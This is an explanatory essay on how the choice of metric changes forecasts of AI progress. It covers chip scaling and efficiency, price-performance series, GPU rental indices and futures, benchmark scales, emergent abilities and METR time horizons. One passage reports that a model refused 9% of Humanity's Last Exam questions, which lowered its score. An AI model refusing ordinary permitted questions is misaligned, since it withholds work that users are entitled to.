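Here C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit takes up per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers divide all the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by S. Its capacitance also falls to 1/S, and it can switch S times as fast. The power per transistor therefore changes by a factor of

(1/S) × (1/S²) × S = 1/S².

The area per transistor also falls to 1/S², so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. Without this, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026). With S = 1.41, a new generation had twice the density and a 41% faster clock, with the same heat per square millimetre. The energy for one switch, proportional to C·V², fell to 1/S³, or 35% of its old value.

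This ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. If V stays fixed while the clock still speeds up by S, power per transistor doesn't fall, and doubling the density doubles the heat per square millimetre. To keep the heat constant, designers would have to slow the clock to 71% of its old speed or leave some transistors idle. The energy per switch still falls, but only to 71% of its previous value each generation.

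Five generations of doubling give 32 times the transistor density, whether or not voltage falls as transistors shrink. Under Dennard's rules, the clock would also run 5.7 times as fast, and each switch would use 1/181 of the energy. If voltage and clock speed stayed fixed, each switch would use 1/5.7 of the energy. A forecaster in 2000 who used clock speed as a proxy for transistor density had decades of data supporting that choice, but clock speed and density diverged within a few years.

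The encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling* describes Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, as a doubling of performance per joule about every 18 months. Dennard's rules imply nearly the same rate. If density doubles every two years and energy per switch falls to 35% each time, efficiency doubles every 16 months. If the voltage stays fixed, it doubles every four years. Efficiency gains slowed after 2000, as the physics suggests, but smaller transistors are not the only source of savings, and efficiency can double faster than every four years in chips designed for one kind of work.

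Forecasters shouldn't combine Epoch AI's trends for the energy efficiency and speed of AI chips, because the two trends measure different things. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) finds that efficiency doubles about every two years, which gives a 29-fold gain over ten years, compared with 102-fold at Koomey's original rate. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) finds that speed in operations on 16-bit numbers grows 36% a year. Power is speed divided by efficiency, so together the trends would imply that chips draw about 3% less power each year (1.36/1.40 = 0.97), but Nvidia's top AI chips have drawn more with each recent generation. The efficiency trend covers leading chips and counts their special circuits for AI arithmetic, while the speed trend leaves out the extra gains from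 those circuits and from number formats made for AI.

The choice of sample can decide a bet. Suppose efficiency doubles every two years in a narrow sample of chips, but every three years in a broader sample that includes ordinary chips. Over four years, it would grow 4-fold in the narrow sample and 2.5-fold in the broader one. A bet that "the efficiency of AI chips will triple in four years" would therefore win on the narrow sample and lose on the broader one.

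### Energy per operation and energy per result

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in Rahman's figures. A watt is one joule per second, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) when the arithmetic circuits run at their maximum rate. If the chip drew the same power but spent 60% of the time waiting for data, each operation would take 1.8 picojoules.

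Moving data also takes energy. A longer wire has more capacitance, so by C·V² sending a bit across a chip takes more energy than sending it within one arithmetic circuit, and fetching it from a separate memory chip takes even more. Moore noted in 1965 that circuits need power mainly to drive their lines and capacitances. Ahmad and Wagner write that long connections still use a large share of the energy in a modern processor core.

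Let a be the energy of one arithmetic operation, m the energy of fetching one number from memory, and n the number of operations the chip performs on that number before it has to fetch another. Then

energy per operation, including the fetch = a + m/n.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 picojoule and m is 100. A chip that serves many users at once can apply each of the model's weights (its stored numbers) to all their requests. With n = 100, an operation takes 1 + 1 = 2 picojoules. A chip that writes text for a single user may fetch each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. With n = 2, an operation takes 1 + 50 = 51 picojoules.

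Suppose a new chip halves a and leaves m unchanged. A bet on the energy of arithmetic would settle as a 50% improvement. The chip with many users would use 25% less energy per operation, 1.5 picojoules instead of 2. The chip with one user would use 1% less, 50.5 picojoules instead of 51. Energy per answer, measured with the model and the number of users fixed, would be a better guide to what AI will cost in electricity than a chip's specification sheet.

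### One new chip and nine bets

The measured improvement between two chip generations can vary widely with the metric, as Huawei's Kirin 9030 shows. Ahmad and Wagner took apart this phone chip, whose predecessor, the Kirin 9020, has nearly the same total area but was made on SMIC's previous process. Suppose two people bet on whether "hardware will improve by at least 25%" from the first chip to the second. The gains below come from the teardown's figures, with efficiency measured as work done per unit of energy.

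| Metric | Gain | At least 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Density, from the area of a nearly unchanged processor core | 1.28× | Yes |
| Density, from gate spacing and the height of circuit rows | 1.22× | No |
| Density of the largest on-chip memory | 1.22× | No |
| Clock speed of the fastest core | 1.10× | No |
| Peak speed of the graphics unit | 1.67× | Yes |
| Efficiency of the smallest cores, whole-number arithmetic | 1.45× | Yes |
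| Efficiency of the smallest cores, decimal arithmetic | 1.24× | No |
| Efficiency of the middle cores, decimal arithmetic | 1.16× | No |
| Efficiency of the middle cores, whole-number arithmetic | 0.93× | No |

The bet settles yes on three of the nine metrics, and on the last one the hardware got worse. The two logic densities differ because the first includes improvements to the core's layout, while the second covers only the basic dimensions. Most of the graphics unit's gain comes from having six blocks of circuits instead of four. Huawei made room for them partly by shrinking each block by 28%, so higher density helped make the graphics unit faster. On the fastest core, higher density contributed to a larger cache (a store of data close to the core) but only a slightly faster clock.

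Memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can fetch from memory each second, would need its own bet. It matters a lot when an AI model serves one user, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly. But it depends partly on a component that neither Huawei nor SMIC makes. The phones in the teardown had memory from Samsung or the Chinese company CXMT, and a change of supplier or memory type could settle a bandwidth bet without any change in the processor's density.

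The same 25% bet on TSMC's move from N3E to N2 would fail for density, which gains just over 15%, and for on-chip memory, which gains 10%. The outcome for speed and energy depends on the chip designer, because TSMC offers a 15% gain in speed or a 30% cut in power, as Lapedus reports, and a designer can't take both in full. If the designer takes the whole power cut, the chip does 43% more work per joule (1/0.7 = 1.43), so a bet on energy pays out. If the designer takes the extra speed instead, neither speed nor energy improves by 25%.

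## Computing power and AI results per dollar

AI developers work to budgets, so forecasters often use price-performance, the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar spent on hardware or rental. They have to choose how to measure the price as well as what to measure on the chip, and one version of the metric can rise while another falls.

### Which operations and which dollars

For a chip that runs for a known time,

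FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use) / cost.

A question asking whether a dollar buys more than 10^18 FLOP could resolve yes or no for the same chip, depending on how it counts computation and costs. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and cost about $26,000 in 2025. If it ran at its peak for four years, it would perform 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of its purchase price. At 40% of the peak, which allows for time spent waiting for data, the figure drops to 1.9 × 10^18. If the server, building and electricity together cost as much as the chip, including them lowers it to 9.7 × 10^17. The four years, the 40% and the doubled cost are illustrative assumptions.

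These differences cancel out of a growth rate only if they stay constant. Suppose a new chip has twice the peak speed of the old one at the same price, but programs achieve 30% of its peak, compared with 40% on the old chip. Buyers then get 50% more computing per dollar, while the specification sheet shows a 100% increase.

The length of the numbers matters too, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter ones. Epoch AI cites Bergal's 2019 estimates that the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs) doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Over ten years, those rates give gains of 5-fold, 10-fold and 47-fold. The fastest trend is uncertain because it seems to rest on about nine data points. Epoch AI's own comparison of 91 GPUs found similar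 rates for 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) is an attempt to put all the number formats on one scale:

TPP = (peak operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers).

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. A chip that performs 4,000 trillion per second on 4-bit numbers has the same TPP, although a plain count of operations would rate it four times higher. TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, which seems fair because shorter numbers speed up a lot of AI work but hold less information.

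TPP can still overstate what a buyer gains. If a new chip keeps the 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations and adds circuits that perform 6,000 trillion 4-bit operations, its TPP rises 50%, to 24,000, when measured in the 4-bit format. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gains nothing. Some legal limits on chips also use TPP, so counting 4-bit operations this way can affect which chips are restricted.

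Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides peak speed on 32-bit numbers by the purchase price in 2024 dollars, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Developers now mostly train AI models with shorter numbers, so this metric misses the speed that chip designers gain by adding circuits for them.

### The average dollar and the best chip

Epoch AI's current series covers purchases from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total TPP of the AI chips sold by the total amount buyers spent on them:

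performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. This gives an average weighted by spending, so a cheap, fast chip that hardly anyone buys barely affects it. In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar (a bit-operation count is operations times bit length). An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters grows by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49%.

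If a question compared only the first and last quarters, the growth rate would be lower: a 2.5-fold rise in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because it starts well below the actual figure for early 2023.

The growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Extrapolating the earlier rate gives 79 years for a hundredfold gain, and extrapolating the later rate gives less than seven. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips imply that the average rose only about 2% between the last two quarters of 2025, when Blackwell chips already made up nearly four-fifths of spending. Another flat stretch until the next generation of chips wouldn't be surprising. The 36% to 66% interval probably understates the uncertainty about the next few years, because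 it comes from resampling 12 quarters that contain one big jump.

Most of the measured gain came from buyers switching chips. Only the H100's price changes in the series, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so the series doesn't reflect any discounts on older chips.

The best chip's price-performance barely changed while the average rose. Google's TPU v6e entered the data in the third quarter of 2024, with 5.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. It still led at the end of 2025, at 5.9 times, and the small increase comes from the inflation adjustment. Over the same five quarters, the average rose from about 1.0 to 2.3 times the H100's figure. A bet that price-performance would double in that period would therefore win if it were resolved using the average dollar, but lose by a wide margin if it were resolved using the best chip.

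Google's lead comes partly from how Epoch AI prices the chips. It prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. If an outside buyer had to pay twice Google's cost, the TPU v6e's advantage over Nvidia's GB300 would shrink from 2.5 times to 1.3 times.

Trade policy can also move the average. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Leaving it out would raise the average for the first quarter of 2025 by about 9%, so a ban on selling it would look like technical progress.

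Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. It raises the growth rate from 45% to 49% a year, because a dollar was worth more in 2023 than in 2025. Over ten years, that still compounds to 54-fold growth instead of 41-fold.

### What the growth rate does to a forecast

The best-known forecast built on hardware prices is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much training compute such a system might need by comparing it to biological quantities, such as the amount of computing a human brain does while a person grows up. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, using trends in spending, computing power per dollar and the efficiency of training methods.

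Cotra assumed that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, faster than the three to four years she had seen from about 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI later examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years, almost exactly Cotra's figure. In the same data, the doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the GPU with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI thought the 2.07-year figure might reflect researchers switching to better GPUs over time, the same effect that drives its newer series.

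The time to a hundredfold gain is ln 100 / ln(1 + annual growth). The table also includes the 37% a year that Epoch AI gave before its 2026 calculation.

| Measure of performance per dollar | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's 32-bit estimate | 17% | 29.2 |
| Best GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | 26% | 19.6 |
| Cotra's assumption | 32% | 16.6 |
| All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 16.3 |
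| Epoch AI's earlier figure | 37% | 14.6 |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 40% | 13.8 |
| Average dollar spent, 2023–2025 | 49% | 11.5 |

How far this shifts a forecast depends on what else is growing. In a simplified version of Cotra's model, let h be the yearly growth factor of price-performance and m the yearly factor by which better training methods reduce the compute required. If spending stays flat and the largest affordable training run is too small by a factor of G, then

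years to wait = ln G / (ln h + ln m).

If G = 10,000 and better methods halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the wait is 13.6 years when price-performance grows 49% a year, 15.6 years at 37%, 16.6 years at Cotra's rate and 21.2 years at Bergal's 32-bit rate. The forecast moves by more than seven years even though the assumptions about brains and algorithms stay the same.

The choice of hardware trend matters much less while budgets are growing fast. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training frontier models (the most capable of their time) rises 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, and without better methods, training compute grows a hundredfold in 2.8 years if hardware improves by 49% a year and in 2.9 years if it improves by 37%, a difference of about two months. But ten years of that spending growth would turn a $1 billion training run into one costing $276 trillion, more than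 the world economy produces in a year. Spending has to slow at some point, and forecasts beyond that point depend heavily on which hardware trend they use.

### Rents that went up

Many AI developers rent their chips, so the computing they get per dollar depends on the hourly rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip was as fast as before, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computing. SemiAnalysis gave a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for April. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, the head of the price-data firm Silicon Data said in August that rents for the H100 and the older A100 had risen about 20% since January and had been roughly flat for 20 days.

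Six months before the shortage, most observers expected H100 rents to drop steeply as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand from AI agents, open models, and image and video generation. Supply also suffered because server makers raised their prices by much more than the cost of memory and other parts rose, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Epoch AI's purchase series would miss the increase in server prices even if it extended into 2026, because it counts only the price of the chip's card or module.

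If customers will pay more for an hour of computing because models now do more valuable work in that hour, then falling FLOP per rental dollar is partly a sign that AI is advancing quickly. A forecaster who treats this fall as a hardware slowdown in a model like Cotra's will predict a later date for transformative AI, when the evidence may point to an earlier one. Higher rents do make the next training run more expensive, at least for developers who rent, so the slowdown is partly real.

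Even the direction of rents depends on the index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with a survey of contract prices. For the H100, this composite fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. A bet that "H100 rents will rise at least 25%" over those months would have won on the one-year contract price and lost on the composite, both of which SemiAnalysis publishes.

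This is partly because on-demand providers set a fixed hourly price and change it only occasionally, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price rises. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. A posted price of $2.80 then means little to a customer who can't rent at that price. Contract prices respond sooner because the buyer and provider negotiate each deal, but they seldom publish the price.

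The composite's design also damps movements. It gives large cloud providers more weight, rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step, temporarily carries missing prices forward and blends in new survey results gradually. These protections against bad data are sensible, but they also delay the response to a real jump. The contract figures are the middle of a range from a survey of more than 100 market participants, and they assume that the customer pays 25% in advance.

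Location, networking and the buyer's urgency widen the price spread further. SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's B200 on Amazon's spot market, where prices change with demand, while its composite index has priced the same chip at $3.68 an hour.

### Futures on an hour of GPU time

In 2026, exchanges tried to make these prices tradable through futures contracts, which fix a price now for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms for contracts on the H100 and the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. The contracts settle in cash against rental indices from Silicon Data, and traders could choose any of the next 36 months. If a buyer agrees to $2.50 an hour and the index settles at $3.00, the buyer receives 730 × $0.50 = $365. ICE, a rival exchange operator, announced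 its own GPU futures based on prices from the data firm Ornn.

Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes the Silicon Data indices as tracking on-demand prices, and warns that a hedge can miss if the index doesn't follow the capacity a customer uses. SemiAnalysis' two H100 series show how large the miss could be. A company that signed a one-year contract for 1,000 H100s in March 2026 instead of October 2025 would pay $0.65 more per GPU-hour, or about $475,000 more each month. If it had hedged with 1,000 futures on an index that behaved like SemiAnalysis' composite series, it would have lost another $29,000 on the futures, because the composite fell by four cents.

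The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, raised similar concerns in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The agency observes that most prices come from private deals between two parties, and that people in the market don't yet agree on what counts as the "compute" being traded. It also asks how to stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own posted rate.

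If a provider has a 10% weight in an index and raises its posted price by $0.50, the index rises by $0.05. That increase is worth $365,000 on 10,000 contracts. A provider that has already sold out wouldn't lose customers by raising its price. The Next Web points out another conflict of interest, which is that CME and several trading firms own stakes in Silicon Data, whose index determines who gets paid.

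CME planned to open trading on 5 October 2026, but the contracts haven't traded yet. The CFTC first extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It then extended the review by at least 60 more days, which rules out a start before early 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The extension applies to futures on chip rents in general, so ICE's contracts probably have to wait too.

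Traders already have a limited market. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. But until some exchange has heavy trading, a quoted forward price for GPU time will be weak evidence of what traders expect.

### The price of a fixed result

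A customer who wants a legal summary or a working program has little reason to care about FLOP. What the customer pays is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task,

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Hardware prices affect the price per token, but so do the size of the model, the software that runs it and the seller's profit margin. The number of tokens depends on how long the model reasons before it answers.

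*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running AI models on benchmarks falls 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed score but rises 3- to 18-fold a year for frontier models. Both can be true because the two trends follow different models. A buyer who needs only a fixed score can switch each year to the cheapest model that reaches it, often a small new model that matches last year's leader. The frontier trend follows the leading models, which developers have made larger and allowed to reason for longer.

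In an invented example, this year's best model scores 50% on a benchmark and costs $100 to run through all the tasks. A year later, a small model scores 50% for $12.50, and the new best model scores 70% for $600. The cost of scoring 50% has fallen 8-fold, while the cost of running the best model has risen 6-fold. A bet that "the cost of running AI on this benchmark will halve within a year" wins if the rules fix the score at 50% but loses if they use the best model.

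Hardware explains only a modest part of the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. If hardware price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year and that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, other causes must account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. At these rates, a hundredfold reduction takes two to three years, compared with 11.5 years from hardware alone. Anyone who uses chip prices as a proxy for the cost of a given AI service will therefore greatly underestimate how fast that cost falls.

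Price per token can mislead in either direction. EconoTimes reports that the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, has asked the CFTC to allow futures on token prices as well as on GPU rents. Token futures would help a company whose token use is steady. But if the price per token halved and a new model used ten times as many tokens for each task, the company's bill would rise fivefold while the futures fell 50%.

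The price of reaching a fixed score can't be measured until some model reaches it. This matters for questions about AI taking over work, because the first system to do a job may be much too expensive to use. If an accountant's yearly audit costs $1 million when AI can first do it, and a human firm charges $1,000, the AI's price would match the firm's in three years if it fell 10-fold a year, or in 4.3 years if it fell 5-fold a year. A question about when AI can do the audit would therefore resolve three or four years before a question about when it can do it for less than people charge.

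## How the choice of test and scale shapes an extrapolation

Comparing the price of an AI audit with an accountant's fee first requires a test showing that an AI system can do the audit. Tests can give very different impressions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the models on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the scores. Fable 5.2 gets 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. It gets 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. It gets 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

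A question on whether a model will score above 60% by the end of 2026 would therefore have resolved yes on the exam but still be open on the other two tests. The improvement over the previous version, Fable 5.1, also depends on the test. The score rose by 13% on the exam (from 65.6%), by 52% on FrontierCode (from 32.4%) and by 131% on the Remote Labor Index (from 17.9%).

The same set of tasks can rank models differently depending on how the results are scored. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, Anthropic reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating. Elo is a scale from chess in which the gap between two ratings implies how often one side beats the other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 61.8% to 61.2%. But Opus has an Elo rating of 1800 and Gemini 1611, which implies that Opus would win about 75% of direct comparisons.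 A bet on which of the two is better at knowledge work would have a different winner under each score.

### Two trends on four scales

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) initially reported a best score of 8%, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) initially reported a best score of 2.5%. Fable 5.2's results came 22 months later on the exam and 13 months later on the index. Both scores rose by about 36 percentage points a year, so a forecaster who plots percentage points will conclude that AI is improving equally fast at exam questions and freelance projects.

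Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), give a different answer because they stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the exam score rose from −2.44 to 1.06, or 1.9 a year, and the index rose from −3.66 to −0.35, or 3.1 a year, which is 1.6 times as fast. If the forecaster measures growth as a ratio, the exam score multiplied by 3.4 each year and the index by 13. But the exam improved faster if the forecaster plots the share of tasks that models fail, which fell by 50% a year on the exam and by 37% a year on the index.

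The last two columns below show when each score would reach 90% if its trend continued from November 2026 on the same scale.

| Scale | Exam, per year | Labor index, per year | Exam at 90% | Labor index at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +36 | +36 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Log odds | +1.9 | +3.1 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| Ratio of scores | ×3.4 | ×13 | January 2027 | February 2027 |
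| Share of failures | −50% | −37% | March 2028 | August 2030 |

A bet that some model will score 90% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027 looks good on two of these scales and bad on the other two. The ratio is the easiest to dismiss, since it would take the index past 100% in March 2027. A line in percentage points also passes 100% eventually. Log odds and failure shares never lead to an impossible score, but their forecasts differ by almost three years. Log odds make sense if each step in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, while failure shares make sense if developers remove a constant fraction of the remaining causes of failure each year. Two data points aren't enough to tell which description is right.

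Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't call that pupil 50% better. Similarly, test scores are fairly good evidence of which model is ahead, but whether progress is speeding up depends on the size of the steps, so the answer can change with the scale.

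The figures behind the table have problems too. The 8% on Humanity's Last Exam came from a model working without tools, while Fable 5.2 could use them. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives 59.0% without tools for Fable 5, a June 2026 model. That is a rise of 51 points in 17 months, which again happens to be 36 points a year. However, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in independent testing and refused 9% of the questions. That score would lower the rate to 32 points a year. If all the refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 got 58% of the other questions right, so most of the gap between 53% and 59.0% may come from its safeguards.

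The trend on the Remote Labor Index depends heavily on one model. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in Anthropic's table would be 21.3%, from Opus 5.5, and the rise since October 2025 would be 19 points instead of 39.

### How scoring can create or remove a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and said nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, forecasters could not use a trend line to anticipate such abilities.

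Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, scores that count only exact answers can jump while the probability that a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly with scale. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all its L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

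score = p^L.

| Accuracy per token | Score on 5-token answers | Score on 50-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 66% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 73% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 82% | 13% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 60.5% |

Suppose models' accuracy per token, p, starts at 90% and rises by two points a year. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every token right in a 50-token answer is p^50, which gives scores of 0.5%, 1.5% and 4.5% in the first three years. A forecaster who draws a straight line from the first score to the last will expect about 8.5% two years later, but the score will be 36%. Tests of the same models on 5-token answers will show steady progress throughout. In practice, a mistake early in an answer tends to cause others, so the rise is probably less steep than p^50.

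Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. Learning increased abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mix, even on a continuous measure.

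*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Their argument shows that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a jump inside the model, but not that the score is the wrong thing to forecast. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric has to be judged by what it implies about mastery of the task as well as by whether it is continuous. Someone who asks for a 50-token command to delete old files needs all 50 tokens right, because a command with one wrong token may delete the wrong files.

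A forecaster can use a smooth measure to predict an abrupt one. Training loss falls fairly predictably as models grow, so the forecaster can extrapolate a larger model's loss and convert it into a test score, using the relationship between loss and score in earlier models. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that this works better once some models have passed the point where scores start to rise. If every model so far scores about 25% on a four-choice test, the score expected from guessing, the curve relating loss to score is flat and doesn't show where that point is.

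### METR's time horizon

The research non-profit METR measures AI models' ability in units of human time, which are easier to interpret than points on a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks each result (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Skilled professionals make timed attempts at a task, typically about four in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate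 instead.

An AI agent then attempts every task, with six runs per task according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and each doubling of the task's length lowers the log odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, so log₂(h₅₀) = α/β. For 80% success the log odds have to be ln 4 = 1.386, which gives

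h₅₀/h₈₀ = 2^(1.386/β).

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio between them is about 5.5, which implies a β of about 0.57. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would heavily affect the result.

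The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task at the horizon can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows what kind of task is involved could therefore be almost certain of winning a bet on a specific two-hour task.

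To get a growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which varies with the years the line covers. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a long-run doubling time of seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over four years, a horizon that doubles every 210 days grows about 120-fold, and one that doubles every 135 days grows about 1,800-fold.

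Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time after 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Traders haven't converged on a figure. In one snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, four bands from "under 3 months" to "4 to 4.5 months" had almost equal prices, totalling 70%.

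### Dating the one-month task

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach one month, because employers could hand whole projects to AI agents that can do a month of skilled work without help. A working month is about 167 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours, divided by 12). To get there from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon has to double 2.06 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months, until July 2027. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

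| Change to the question or the estimate | Date of the one-month task |
|---|---|
| None (50% success, doubling every 3.6 months) | July 2027 |
| Doubling every 129 days | August 2027 |
| Doubling every seven months | February 2028 |
| A calendar month of 730 hours | February 2028 |
| 80% success, with GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 | March 2028 |
| Maintainers reject a third of the work that passes tests | February 2028 |
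| Tasks from a field where horizons are a tenth as long | July 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter than measured | February or November 2027 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when models reach a given time horizon by almost nine months. Metavert gives a similar gap for the leading models on the older suite, with horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons grow at about the same rate, so the delay stays roughly constant unless the doubling time changes.

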